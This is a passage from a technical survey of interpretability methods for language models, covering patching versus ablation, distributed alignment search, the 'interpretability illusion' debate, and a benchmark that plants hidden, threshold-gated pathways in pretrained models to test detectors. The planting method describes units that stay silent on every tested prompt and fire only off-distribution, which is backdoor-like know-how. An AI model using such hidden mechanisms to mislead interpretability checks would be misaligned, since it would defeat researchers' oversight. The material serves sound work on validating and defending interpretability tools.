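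The numbers fit this conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. The partner of a bird on water is a bird on land, so its background favors the other answer. A network that had stopped using the background should give a prediction somewhere between the two, so some distance would remain even after a perfect erasure. Damage to other information would also add to the distance. The partner's activations have an advantage because they bring in the same opposite background as the comparison image.

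A more direct test would apply the same erasure to both images and compare the two edited predictions. If they still differ, the background is influencing the prediction in a way the erasure didn't block. If the erasure shifts both images' scores by the same amount, that shift cancels out.

### When patching flips an answer and deletion doesn't

Projection can also act on a model's weights. Khemais analyzes edits to one component at a time. If a head computes a vector a(x) and its output matrix is W, projecting a direction u out of the matrix gives W(I − uuᵀ). For every input, this subtracts

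(Wu)(u·a(x))

from what the head writes. Khemais calls such a term a carrier. It has a fixed direction v = Wu and a strength α(x) = u·a(x) that depends on the input. If the decision depends on the sign of a linear score, each carrier adds βα(x) to that score, where β measures how strongly the score responds to v.

Patching a carrier copies its strength from a donor input into a run on a receiver input, while ablating it removes the term. The score at the receiver changes by

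patching: β[α(donor) − α(receiver)]

ablation: −βα(receiver)

Suppose a positive score means "are" and a negative score means "is". The donor sentence has a plural subject and the receiver sentence has a singular one. Two heads each have β = 1, and each contributes −0.5 to the score on the receiver sentence and +1 on the donor sentence. Nothing else affects the score.

| Run on the singular sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total | Answer |
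|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | is |
| Head 1 patched from the plural sentence | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | are |
| Head 1 deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | is |

Patching either head flips the answer, but deleting either one doesn't. Patching has a larger effect because it removes the evidence for "is", which adds 0.5, and also inserts evidence for "are", which adds 1. The second head contributes −0.5 throughout, whereas self-repair would have changed its contribution. Someone who saw only the deletions might wrongly conclude that the model had repaired itself, or that the heads don't matter.

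The opposite disagreement is also possible. A carrier that contributes −3 to the score for both sentences has no effect when patched, but deleting it raises the score by 3. Deletion measures a carrier's level relative to zero, which includes any constant offset, while patching measures only the difference between two inputs. Projecting to the average of the two inputs removes the constant and gives half the patching effect, which is 0.75 in the table's example.

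Khemais proves that, for one component and one input, projecting a direction out of the weights has exactly the same effect as projecting it out of the component's activation. In five small trained networks, the two differed by less than 0.00001 logits. The disagreement therefore comes from the value that replaces the carrier, not from editing the weights, although the paper presents it as one between changing a single run and changing the weights behind every run.

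Khemais found a milder version of this in a small transformer trained on a synthetic lookup task. Patching the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs. Ablating the same site left 57% of the receiver's answers correct, so the site mattered, but less than patching alone would suggest.

### Deleting a term or projecting the whole stream

INLP and LEACE usually act on the whole activation, so they also remove what other components wrote in the same direction. For example, if one carrier writes 2 × (1, 0) and another writes 5 × (0.6, 0.8), the total is (5, 4). Deleting the first carrier leaves (3, 4). Projecting (1, 0) out of the total leaves (0, 4), because the second carrier also wrote 3 in that direction. The two operations agree for every input only if the remaining carriers are perpendicular to the removed direction.

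Deleting a term therefore tests one component's contribution, while projecting a direction out of the residual stream tests whether later layers depend on that direction, whichever component wrote to it. Later components can write to it again unless the researcher repeats the projection at every layer.

### Conditional collapse

If an edit removes everything that distinguishes two inputs, the model has to treat them alike. Khemais calls this conditional collapse when both inputs end up at the average of their original scores. Let s̄ be that average, q̄ the average amount that the deletion removes from the two scores, and D the difference between the inputs that survives. After the deletion, the scores are

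donor: s̄ − q̄ + D/2

receiver: s̄ − q̄ − D/2

Both scores equal s̄ exactly when q̄ and D are zero. In the example with two heads, the original scores are +2 and −1, so s̄ = 0.5. Deleting both heads gives D = 0 but q̄ = 0.5, so both sentences score 0, which favors neither answer. Replacing each head's contribution with its average over the two sentences, 0.25, gives both sentences a score of 0.5. The model then answers "are" for both, which is correct only for the plural sentence. A researcher who tested only plural sentences would see no damage.

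In Khemais's lookup task, a marker indicates whether the network should use a displayed key as it stands or first undo a fixed scrambling. In one network, deleting a direction from one head made the network undo the scrambling on 93% of the queries where it shouldn't have. Also deleting part of the following MLP layer made the network instead use 98% of the scrambled keys as they stood. Taken separately, the two results suggest different roles for the head. Two deletions that both met the conditions for collapse would have to agree, but the larger one violated them, with a q̄ of 6.3 compared with an s̄ of 4.2, which is enough to reverse the answer.

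The conditions are strict, and real networks meet them only approximately. Khemais derived a version with tolerances, which guaranteed the predicted collapse in 10% of the cases tested, although the collapse occurred in 44.5% of them.

The theory also assumes that deleting one carrier leaves the others unchanged, which is generally false when an MLP layer takes the output of a deleted head as input. Khemais measured the resulting error as the largest gap between the predicted score and the edited network's actual score. Across 14 deletions, a clear cutoff in this error seemed to separate those where the theory predicted the network's answers well from those where it didn't. Khemais then fixed the cutoff and applied it to all 39 possible deletions in the same five networks. It failed on nine of them, six of which were new.

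The theory still predicted the right answer less often when the gap was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over all 39 deletions and −0.85 over the 25 new ones. On a different task in another small network, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 deletions. This isn't very surprising, since a larger error in the predicted score will naturally produce more wrong predictions about its sign. The gap can be used to rank deletions by how far to trust the theory, but it doesn't provide a threshold.

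### What a projection can establish about use

Suppose that erasing the direction for grammatical number at one layer makes a model confuse "is" and "are" but leaves its other predictions unchanged. This is good evidence that the intact model uses something in that direction to choose the verb, provided that random directions that move the activation equally far do much less damage, and that setting the erased component to zero or to its mean gives similar results. The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. When Khemais ablated the first MLP layer, 99.3% of the answers were either correct or the one expected from taking the key at face value, so the network could still look things up and had lost only the ability to choose between the two readings.

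The direction may still represent something that merely accompanies number, such as a final "s". To separate the two, researchers can fit the erasure on examples in which number and the final "s" vary independently, including plurals like "children". Wang and Lu did something similar when they balanced the type of bird against the background before fitting their erasures.

If the model's behavior doesn't change, this shows only that the model doesn't need the linearly readable form of number at that layer and position, at least for the sentences tested. It may still use number in a nonlinear form, read it from another position, or compute it again later. It may also rely on the erased direction when that direction is intact, with self-repair making up for the loss after erasure.

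## Subspace patching that works through a direction the model does not use

Erasing the direction for grammatical number should make a model confuse "is" and "are". Patching tests a more specific prediction, that copying the value along that direction from a plural sentence into a singular one should make the model answer "are". A successful patch suggests that the model stores number along that direction, but a patch can also succeed by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that normally stays constant. A method that searches for successful patches can find such combinations.

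### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher writes a short program that would solve the task, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer and a number of directions. DAS then learns that number of perpendicular unit vectors by using them for subspace patching on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the program computes the answer that should follow if the variable took its value from the source input. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make the network more likely to give that answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the program's answer.

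Learning the directions matters because a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality checks with an IIA of up to 100%. Searching over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%, and guessing gives about 50%.

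A subspace can have a perfect IIA without representing what it seems to. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". Further training split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation.

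Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They describe the test as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behavior from random structure. But with a large enough layer, DAS can find an alignment that scores above chance even in a network that has learned nothing.

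### Two directions that do nothing on their own

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a patch can succeed in a layer that the model doesn't use for the task. Suppose an MLP layer has two hidden units, with activations (1, 0) on a singular sentence and (5, 0) on a plural one. The layer adds twice the second unit's activation to the score for "are" over "is". That activation is 0 on both sentences, so the layer doesn't affect the choice. On the singular sentence, the rest of the network gives a score of −3, so the model chooses "is".

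We now patch from the plural sentence into the singular one along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The coordinate along v is 1/√2 in the singular sentence and 5/√2 in the plural one, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2).

| Direction patched | Activation | Layer adds | Total score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | −3 | is |
| First coordinate | (5, 0) | 0 | −3 | is |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 | −3 | is |
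| Whole activation | (5, 0) | 0 | −3 | is |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | +4 | +1 | are |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −2) | −4 | −7 | is |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant, because it could change the output but doesn't vary. The diagonal combines them. The two sentences differ along v because they differ in the first coordinate, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second coordinate, which is otherwise always 0.

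The last two rows could also mean that the layer has two active directions, the diagonals, whose effects always cancel. The arithmetic fits either interpretation, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the example.

### The name-order experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The layer-8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

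The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name order in the hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names and templates absent from training. A successful patch should make the model choose the repeated name.

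| Patched part | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a component that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, removing the part the model ignores makes little difference. The direction learned there is also close to the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

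Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence against the idea that the trained MLP contains two meaningful signals that happen to cancel, because random weights contain no learned signals.

They argue that such directions should be common. Suppose one component sends a signal through the residual stream to another, with an unused MLP between them. The MLP's output matrix can usually write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of hidden units would imitate the signal. The MLP also reads the stream, so its hidden units vary with the signal, even along directions its output matrix ignores. A patch can combine these two kinds of direction. The argument explains why both kinds should exist in many layers, but not how often a patch combining them would be strong enough to mislead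 anyone.

### Facts and weight edits

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for each pair of facts to make the model give one fact's answer in place of the other's, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Patching along these directions often worked in MLP layers where swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. As before, removing the component of each direction that the model ignores eliminated the effect.

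They connect this result to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by adding a simple correction to an MLP's output matrix. Across a range of middle layers, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction of the MLP's activation. When they removed the component of that direction that the model ignores, the approximations raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can therefore work by creating a new path through a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit isn't evidence of where the original fact is stored, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

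### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information.

Their main technical objection is to the test that removes the ignored component. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit seems to carry the signal, but part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies in directions the output ignores. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect. The test therefore seems to reject a good direction.

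This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled to that length, the patch recovers 100% of the effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales the vector, but say this would make the apparent illusion larger. By the arithmetic, it would make the apparent illusion smaller.

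The rescaled test has a different flaw in this toy model, where it passes every direction that has any effect on the output. The output is a single number, so only one line in the hidden space affects it, and all of these directions reduce to that line, including the supposedly illusory (1, 1, 0)/√2. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers, so the test could tell directions apart there. The objection therefore weakens the toy model as an illustration of the test more than it weakens the GPT-2 result.

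Wu and colleagues also point out that natural activations occupy only part of the space, and that this part can include directions a later layer does not use. Having an unused component is therefore not a fault in itself. They also say that interchange interventions stay within the natural region by construction. This is true when the whole activation is swapped, but can fail when only a subspace is. In the toy example, natural activations have equal first and third values and a second value of 0. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) along the third unit and (3, 2, 1) along the illusory direction. Both results are unnatural and output 5, but only the second activates a unit that is always 0 on real inputs.

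Even this difference depends on treating the individual units as meaningful. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the toy model's hidden space makes the illusory direction look like the genuine carrier. They argue that a real transformer is different because attention heads and MLPs do distinct jobs, and a similar rotation would have to mix them.

Another objection is that the MLP direction flipped just 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that an intervention can remove a large share of the logit difference while changing little. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of it. But GPT-2's average logit difference is 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6 to 1. That is a real effect for one component, though anyone who chose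 locations by IIA would have passed over this MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two teams agree on where the signal is.

The factual-recall experiment is easier to criticize because DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that the direction only had to produce one known answer and would probably not generalize to other facts. Their objection undermines any claim based on this experiment about how a carefully trained DAS behaves. It doesn't undermine the link to ROME, because ROME also edits one fact at a time.

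### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Patching the MLP direction had a larger effect than patching the whole MLP activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and traces much of it to how DAS is trained. It also proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-unit example, patching the two diagonals changes the output by +4 and −4, which sum to 0, the effect of patching the whole activation.

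DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the answer has flipped. It therefore rewards directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally counteract. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the final residual-stream vector, where patching the whole vector has exactly the effect of replacing the entire input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained on movie-review sentiment had three times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of maximizing the answer's probability, removed most of the excess.

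This complicates Makelov and colleagues' advice to run DAS on the residual stream. Every signal from earlier layers at that position has to pass through the stream, so none can bypass the patch as it can in an MLP. But in their own residual-stream experiment, patching the learned direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%). An excess on its own doesn't prove that a patch used a hidden pathway, since very little computation follows the final residual-stream vector. It does mean that a larger effect is not better evidence that the direction carries the concept. IIA can hide the excess because it records only whether the answer flipped, not how far the patch pushed it past the threshold.

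### How far interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) consider interventions more generally. In their disc example, the patched point lies √2 times the radius from the center, which is the worst case. If both natural points are chosen at random from the disc, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

Learning the axes, as DAS does, doesn't remove the problem. Patched vectors are sure to stay natural only if every value along the learned directions can occur with every value along the others. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patches on this basis, since its method looks for subspaces that share little information instead of optimizing the effect of a patch. The two diagonals in the example would not qualify as such subspaces, because on natural inputs each coordinate determines the other.

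Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it to 100 contexts at four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few learned features, then reconstructs the activation from them. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural vectors.
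- For DAS, they used a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many directions to patch, and compared 1,000 patched vectors with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to find that all three methods move activations further than they naturally vary. This is the average distance that points in one cloud would have to travel to reproduce another. They stress that the finding doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims made with them, because the distance measures how far activations moved and not what effect the movement had.

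Some researchers now report such checks alongside their results. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered and patched activations in Gemma 3 and added noise to them. The altered vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The paper describes both ranges as falling well within natural variation, but the natural cosines mostly lay between 0.997 and 1, so a value just over 0.99 would be unusual.

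Cosine similarity can also miss large changes when a few coordinates dominate. In the earlier vector, with one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, reversing the sign of every small coordinate leaves the length unchanged and gives a cosine of 0.992. The paper's other check, which applied the same interventions at the next token position, is more informative. They moved activations about as far there but affected the model's stated confidence much less. Generic damage from large shifts therefore doesn't explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

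### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it has no effect on the later computation in question. Let ψ be that computation and X a set of activations. A shift v is in the behavioral null-space if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

A patch can leave the output unchanged even when no weight matrix ignores the patched direction. Suppose a coordinate is usually 1 when another feature is low and 4 when that feature is high, and later layers read only the coordinate's sign. Copying the 1 into an activation where the other feature is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

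A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway or causes what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioral change, which alters the output only in contexts that were not tested. They illustrate a dormant change by extending their earlier example, in which adding the average difference between two classes activates an otherwise silent unit. The extension adds a third possible answer, C, and a context value that favors it. The patched network gives the expected answer, A, while the context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it switches to C, although no natural activation in the example produces C while the context value is below 1. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would see the patch succeed every time. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

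The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. For example, if a matrix row is (1, −1) and its input shifts by (1, 1), the two products change by 1 and −1, so the row's total stays the same. The shift is harmless to a claim about what the row computes but invalidates a claim about how much each weight contributes. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues drew a simpler distinction between finding "a" computational pathway that does something and finding "the" pathway that does it. A hidden pathway can support the first claim, since the network can compute the answer that way, but not the second.

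Much of the dispute over DAS is about this distinction. Patching the MLP direction does shift GPT-2 toward the other name, so Wu and colleagues are right that the direction reflects a real property of the model. But Makelov and colleagues are right that this is poor evidence about how GPT-2 uses name order on ordinary sentences. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* plants hidden pathways with known effects to test whether researchers can detect such cases.

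### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train DAS to produce natural-looking activations as well as the right answers. If a patch is supposed to change a sentence from singular to plural and leave its tense alone, the result should resemble activations from real plural sentences in that tense. The average of such activations is the counterfactual latent vector, c. For a patched vector ĥ, the added loss is

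½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

It is smallest when ĥ equals c. Training minimizes this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus the usual DAS loss.

In the 7-billion-parameter model from *Interpretability at Scale*, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues had to generate extra inputs for this experiment because the original dataset contained few with the required combinations of values.

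They also tested a version that applies the loss only along the directions for the variables of interest. They built artificial activations for ten classes, with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. Replacing the usual DAS loss with this one reduced the distance along the meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 99.7% with the DAS loss and 99.9% with the new one.

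Directions trained with the new loss also transferred better between a group of closely spaced classes and a group of widely spaced ones. Across 30 training runs, divergence on the training group explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group. But these runs used different losses, so the correlation may partly reflect some other advantage of the new loss.

The remedy penalizes harmless shifts as well as pernicious ones. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating them. In the two-unit example, c is (5, 0), and the diagonal patch lands at (3, 2), a distance of 2.8. Tilting the patch direction to 30 degrees from the first axis gives about (4, 1.7), a distance of only 2, but the layer still adds about 3.5 to the score. That is enough to change the answer to "are" through the same dormant unit. A strong enough penalty would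 push the direction to the first axis, where the patch correctly has no effect, but the researcher would need to know how strong to make it.

The target vector can also be misleading, because the researcher chooses which activations to average based on a hypothesis about which variables matter.

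## Hidden pathways planted in language models as a test with known answers

A penalty can make patched activations look more natural, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular successful patch used a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling. Such a method would also be hard to test on a trained language model, because nobody knows the model's full mechanism and so nobody can check the method's answers.

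Tracr's compiled transformers avoid this problem, but *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that they are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* instead trains more ordinary transformers to follow a chosen circuit, and penalizes them whenever patching a component outside the circuit changes the output. This makes the outside components irrelevant on the task's own inputs, but not necessarily on others, so an off-distribution intervention could still activate a pathway outside the known circuit.

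Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen take the opposite approach in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They add a wrong mechanism that they know completely to a pretrained model whose own mechanism remains unknown.

### Planting a wrong mechanism

The idea has precedents in image classifiers. Researchers sometimes study a unit by generating a synthetic image that activates it strongly. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) presents a six-unit "fooling circuit" that detects whether an image is natural or synthetic. On natural images, its output unit responds to feathers, but the image generated for that unit shows a donut. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a second method from the 2023 paper, which gives units a negative bias large enough to keep them inactive on natural images. Synthetic images produce stronger activations, which overcome the bias.

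Liu and Chen use a similar threshold in language models. In outline, a planted unit computes

g · max(0, u·h − τ)

where h is an activation vector, u is a planted direction and τ is a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches. The unit therefore writes nothing on any of these prompts, and the code checks that planting it leaves every ordinary decision unchanged. An intervention that pushes h past the threshold turns the unit on. The gain g is set so that each standard deviation of overshoot changes the logit difference by 3.

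There are four families of pathway:

- Silent pathways use units that are inactive on every benchmark prompt.
- Hijack pathways push neurons that the model ordinarily uses beyond their usual range.
- Distributed pathways spread the unusual activity over many neurons.
- In-range pathways keep every neuron within its usual range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three are visible in individual units, while the fourth is not.

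Liu and Chen label an intervention by measuring its effect twice, once with the planted pathway switched on and once with it off. Suppose a patch gives the predicted answer a margin of 3 logits with the pathway on and −1 with it off. The pathway supplies 4 logits, and the patch would fail without it. They call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathway supplies more than half of the margin. They can apply this label without knowing how the rest of the model works.

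The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task depends on the gender of a sentence's subject, and the other is subject–verb agreement. The planted pathway sits two or four layers after the point of intervention. The study covers 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, including runs without planted pathways and some side experiments.

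### Measuring distance, or measuring dependence

The simplest detectors ask how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. Nearest-neighbor distance compares it with the closest natural activations. The local PCA distance that Grant and colleagues use first fits a flat surface to a neighborhood of natural activations, then measures how far the patched activation lies from that surface. Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as larger if activations rarely vary in that direction, is

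D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones.

*reward-lens* includes a detector of this last kind. By default, it flags any patched activation with D above 2, and classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. But a patch that works through the model's ordinary mechanism can also have an effect that large. The threshold for D is also questionable, because the average of D² equals the number of dimensions for natural Gaussian data. With 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about 28, so the formula as written would flag nearly every activation.

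Grant and colleagues also propose a test for harmless divergence. It projects the patched activation onto a local approximation of the natural activations, then adds the remainder to natural activations to see whether the output changes.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), Liu and Chen's own method, looks at what happens after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Record the usual range of each later MLP neuron across ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run.
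2. Run the intervention and measure the margin, LD, in favor of that answer.
3. Run it again, clamping each later neuron to its usual range, and measure the new margin, LD_clamped.
4. Divide the lost margin by the median margin on ordinary prompts.

The formula is

HPC = (LD − LD_clamped) / LD_natural

Suppose a neuron normally stays between 0 and 1, and a patch drives it to 6. If clamping it back to 1 lowers the margin from 4 to −0.5, the drop is 4.5. Dividing that by the ordinary median of 3 gives an HPC of 1.5. The method needs no labels for which interventions are genuine, so researchers can also apply it to unmodified models.

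Other versions replace the clamping step. One silences only the neurons that are never active on ordinary prompts, much like the check for newly active units that Grant and colleagues suggest. Two others project the later activations onto natural ones, one using the main directions of variation for the answer and the other using a local neighborhood.

### Why distance points the wrong way

Liu and Chen measured each detector by its AUC, which here is the chance that it scores a wrong-mechanism success higher than a genuine one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

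| Detector | Gender: silent | Gender: hijack | Gender: distributed | Gender: in-range | Agreement: in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Test for harmless divergence | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
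| HPC, silencing inactive units | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HPC, clamping to range | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| HPC, main directions | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| HPC, local projection | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbor distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, so successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Scores on the agreement task were similar in GPT-2 and Qwen but near chance in the two Pythia models.

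Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in activation flip the model's answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. For example, suppose the model starts 4 logits in favor of the original answer, and its own mechanism shifts the margin by 1 logit for each unit that a patch moves the activation. That mechanism alone flips the answer only if the patch moves the activation by more than 4 units. If a planted pathway adds 3 more logits for every unit beyond the first, the answer flips once the activation has moved more than 1.75 units.

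Over all interventions, including failures, local PCA distance identified pathway-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 in the three visible families, because large edits are more likely to turn on a planted unit. But among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers cite as evidence, the relationship often reverses.

### When only the combination is unnatural

Range clamping had an average AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 in the visible families across all models and both tasks. Silencing inactive units worked for silent pathways, but its AUC was only 0.51 to 0.77 for hijack and distributed pathways, whose neurons are also active on ordinary prompts.

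Range clamping looks weaker when Liu and Chen pool the interventions from GPT-2's gender configurations, with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.77 in the visible families. But they converted scores to ranks within each configuration before pooling, which can lower the pooled AUC of even a perfect detector. For example, if wrong-mechanism successes make up 90% of one configuration and 10% of another of equal size, many wrong-mechanism successes in the first get middling ranks, as do many genuine successes in the second. A detector that makes no mistakes within either configuration then gets a pooled AUC of about 0.68.

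Range clamping handles in-range pathways poorly. Its AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, and 0.39 on Qwen's gender task. In GPT-2, it was 0.94 on the agreement task but 0.54 on the gender task.

An example from Grant and colleagues shows why individual ranges can miss such a pathway. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y determines the answer. On natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the answer. Now copy h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The result is (1, 3, 1, 1), and y changes from 1 to −1. The answer matches the source's, although the patch didn't touch the coordinates that normally determine it.

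Range clamping changes nothing if 1 and 3 are both ordinary values for h₁ and h₂ under either answer. Projecting (1, 3) back onto the line h₁ = h₂ gives (2, 2), which returns y to 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example shows why the projection versions of HPC have a better chance than range clamping.

Local projection raised the AUC for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. The AUC was only 0.57 on GPT-2's gender task and 0.48 on Qwen's. No detector was reliably better than chance on Qwen's gender task, although only 6 of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to be scored.

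Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on another graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUC for range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations and random seeds varied much less.

### Learned directions find the planted pathways

DAS learns directions that make patches succeed, and its training objective does not favor the model's own mechanism over a planted pathway. When Liu and Chen trained it with visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. They attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal for agreement. With in-range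 pathways, the share on the gender task was lower, at 6% to 25%.

DAS can also trigger a pathway that was absent when its directions were learned. Liu and Chen learned directions in the unmodified models, then applied them with visible pathways in place, sometimes pushing further than an ordinary patch. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of successes were pathway-dominated. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the usual DAS objective rewards effects larger than those of replacing the entire input, so overshooting is a practical concern.

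Liu and Chen then barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, which were the 32 directions along which activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's gender task, this restricted search succeeded on only 1.3% of examples without planted pathways, but on 12% to 26% with visible ones. All of the successes with visible pathways were pathway-dominated.

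As a remedy, they added a term to the DAS objective that penalizes pushing later MLP activations away from their main directions of variation for the intended answer. The counterfactual latent loss instead acts on the patched vector itself. They tested the MLP penalty only in GPT-2, at one site. The table gives the gender results for directions trained with the pathways present.

| Pathway | Success without penalty | Pathway-dominated share | Success with penalty | Pathway-dominated share |
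|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98.0% | 98.5% | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Hijack | 94.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 4.7% |
| Distributed | 96.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 4.5% |

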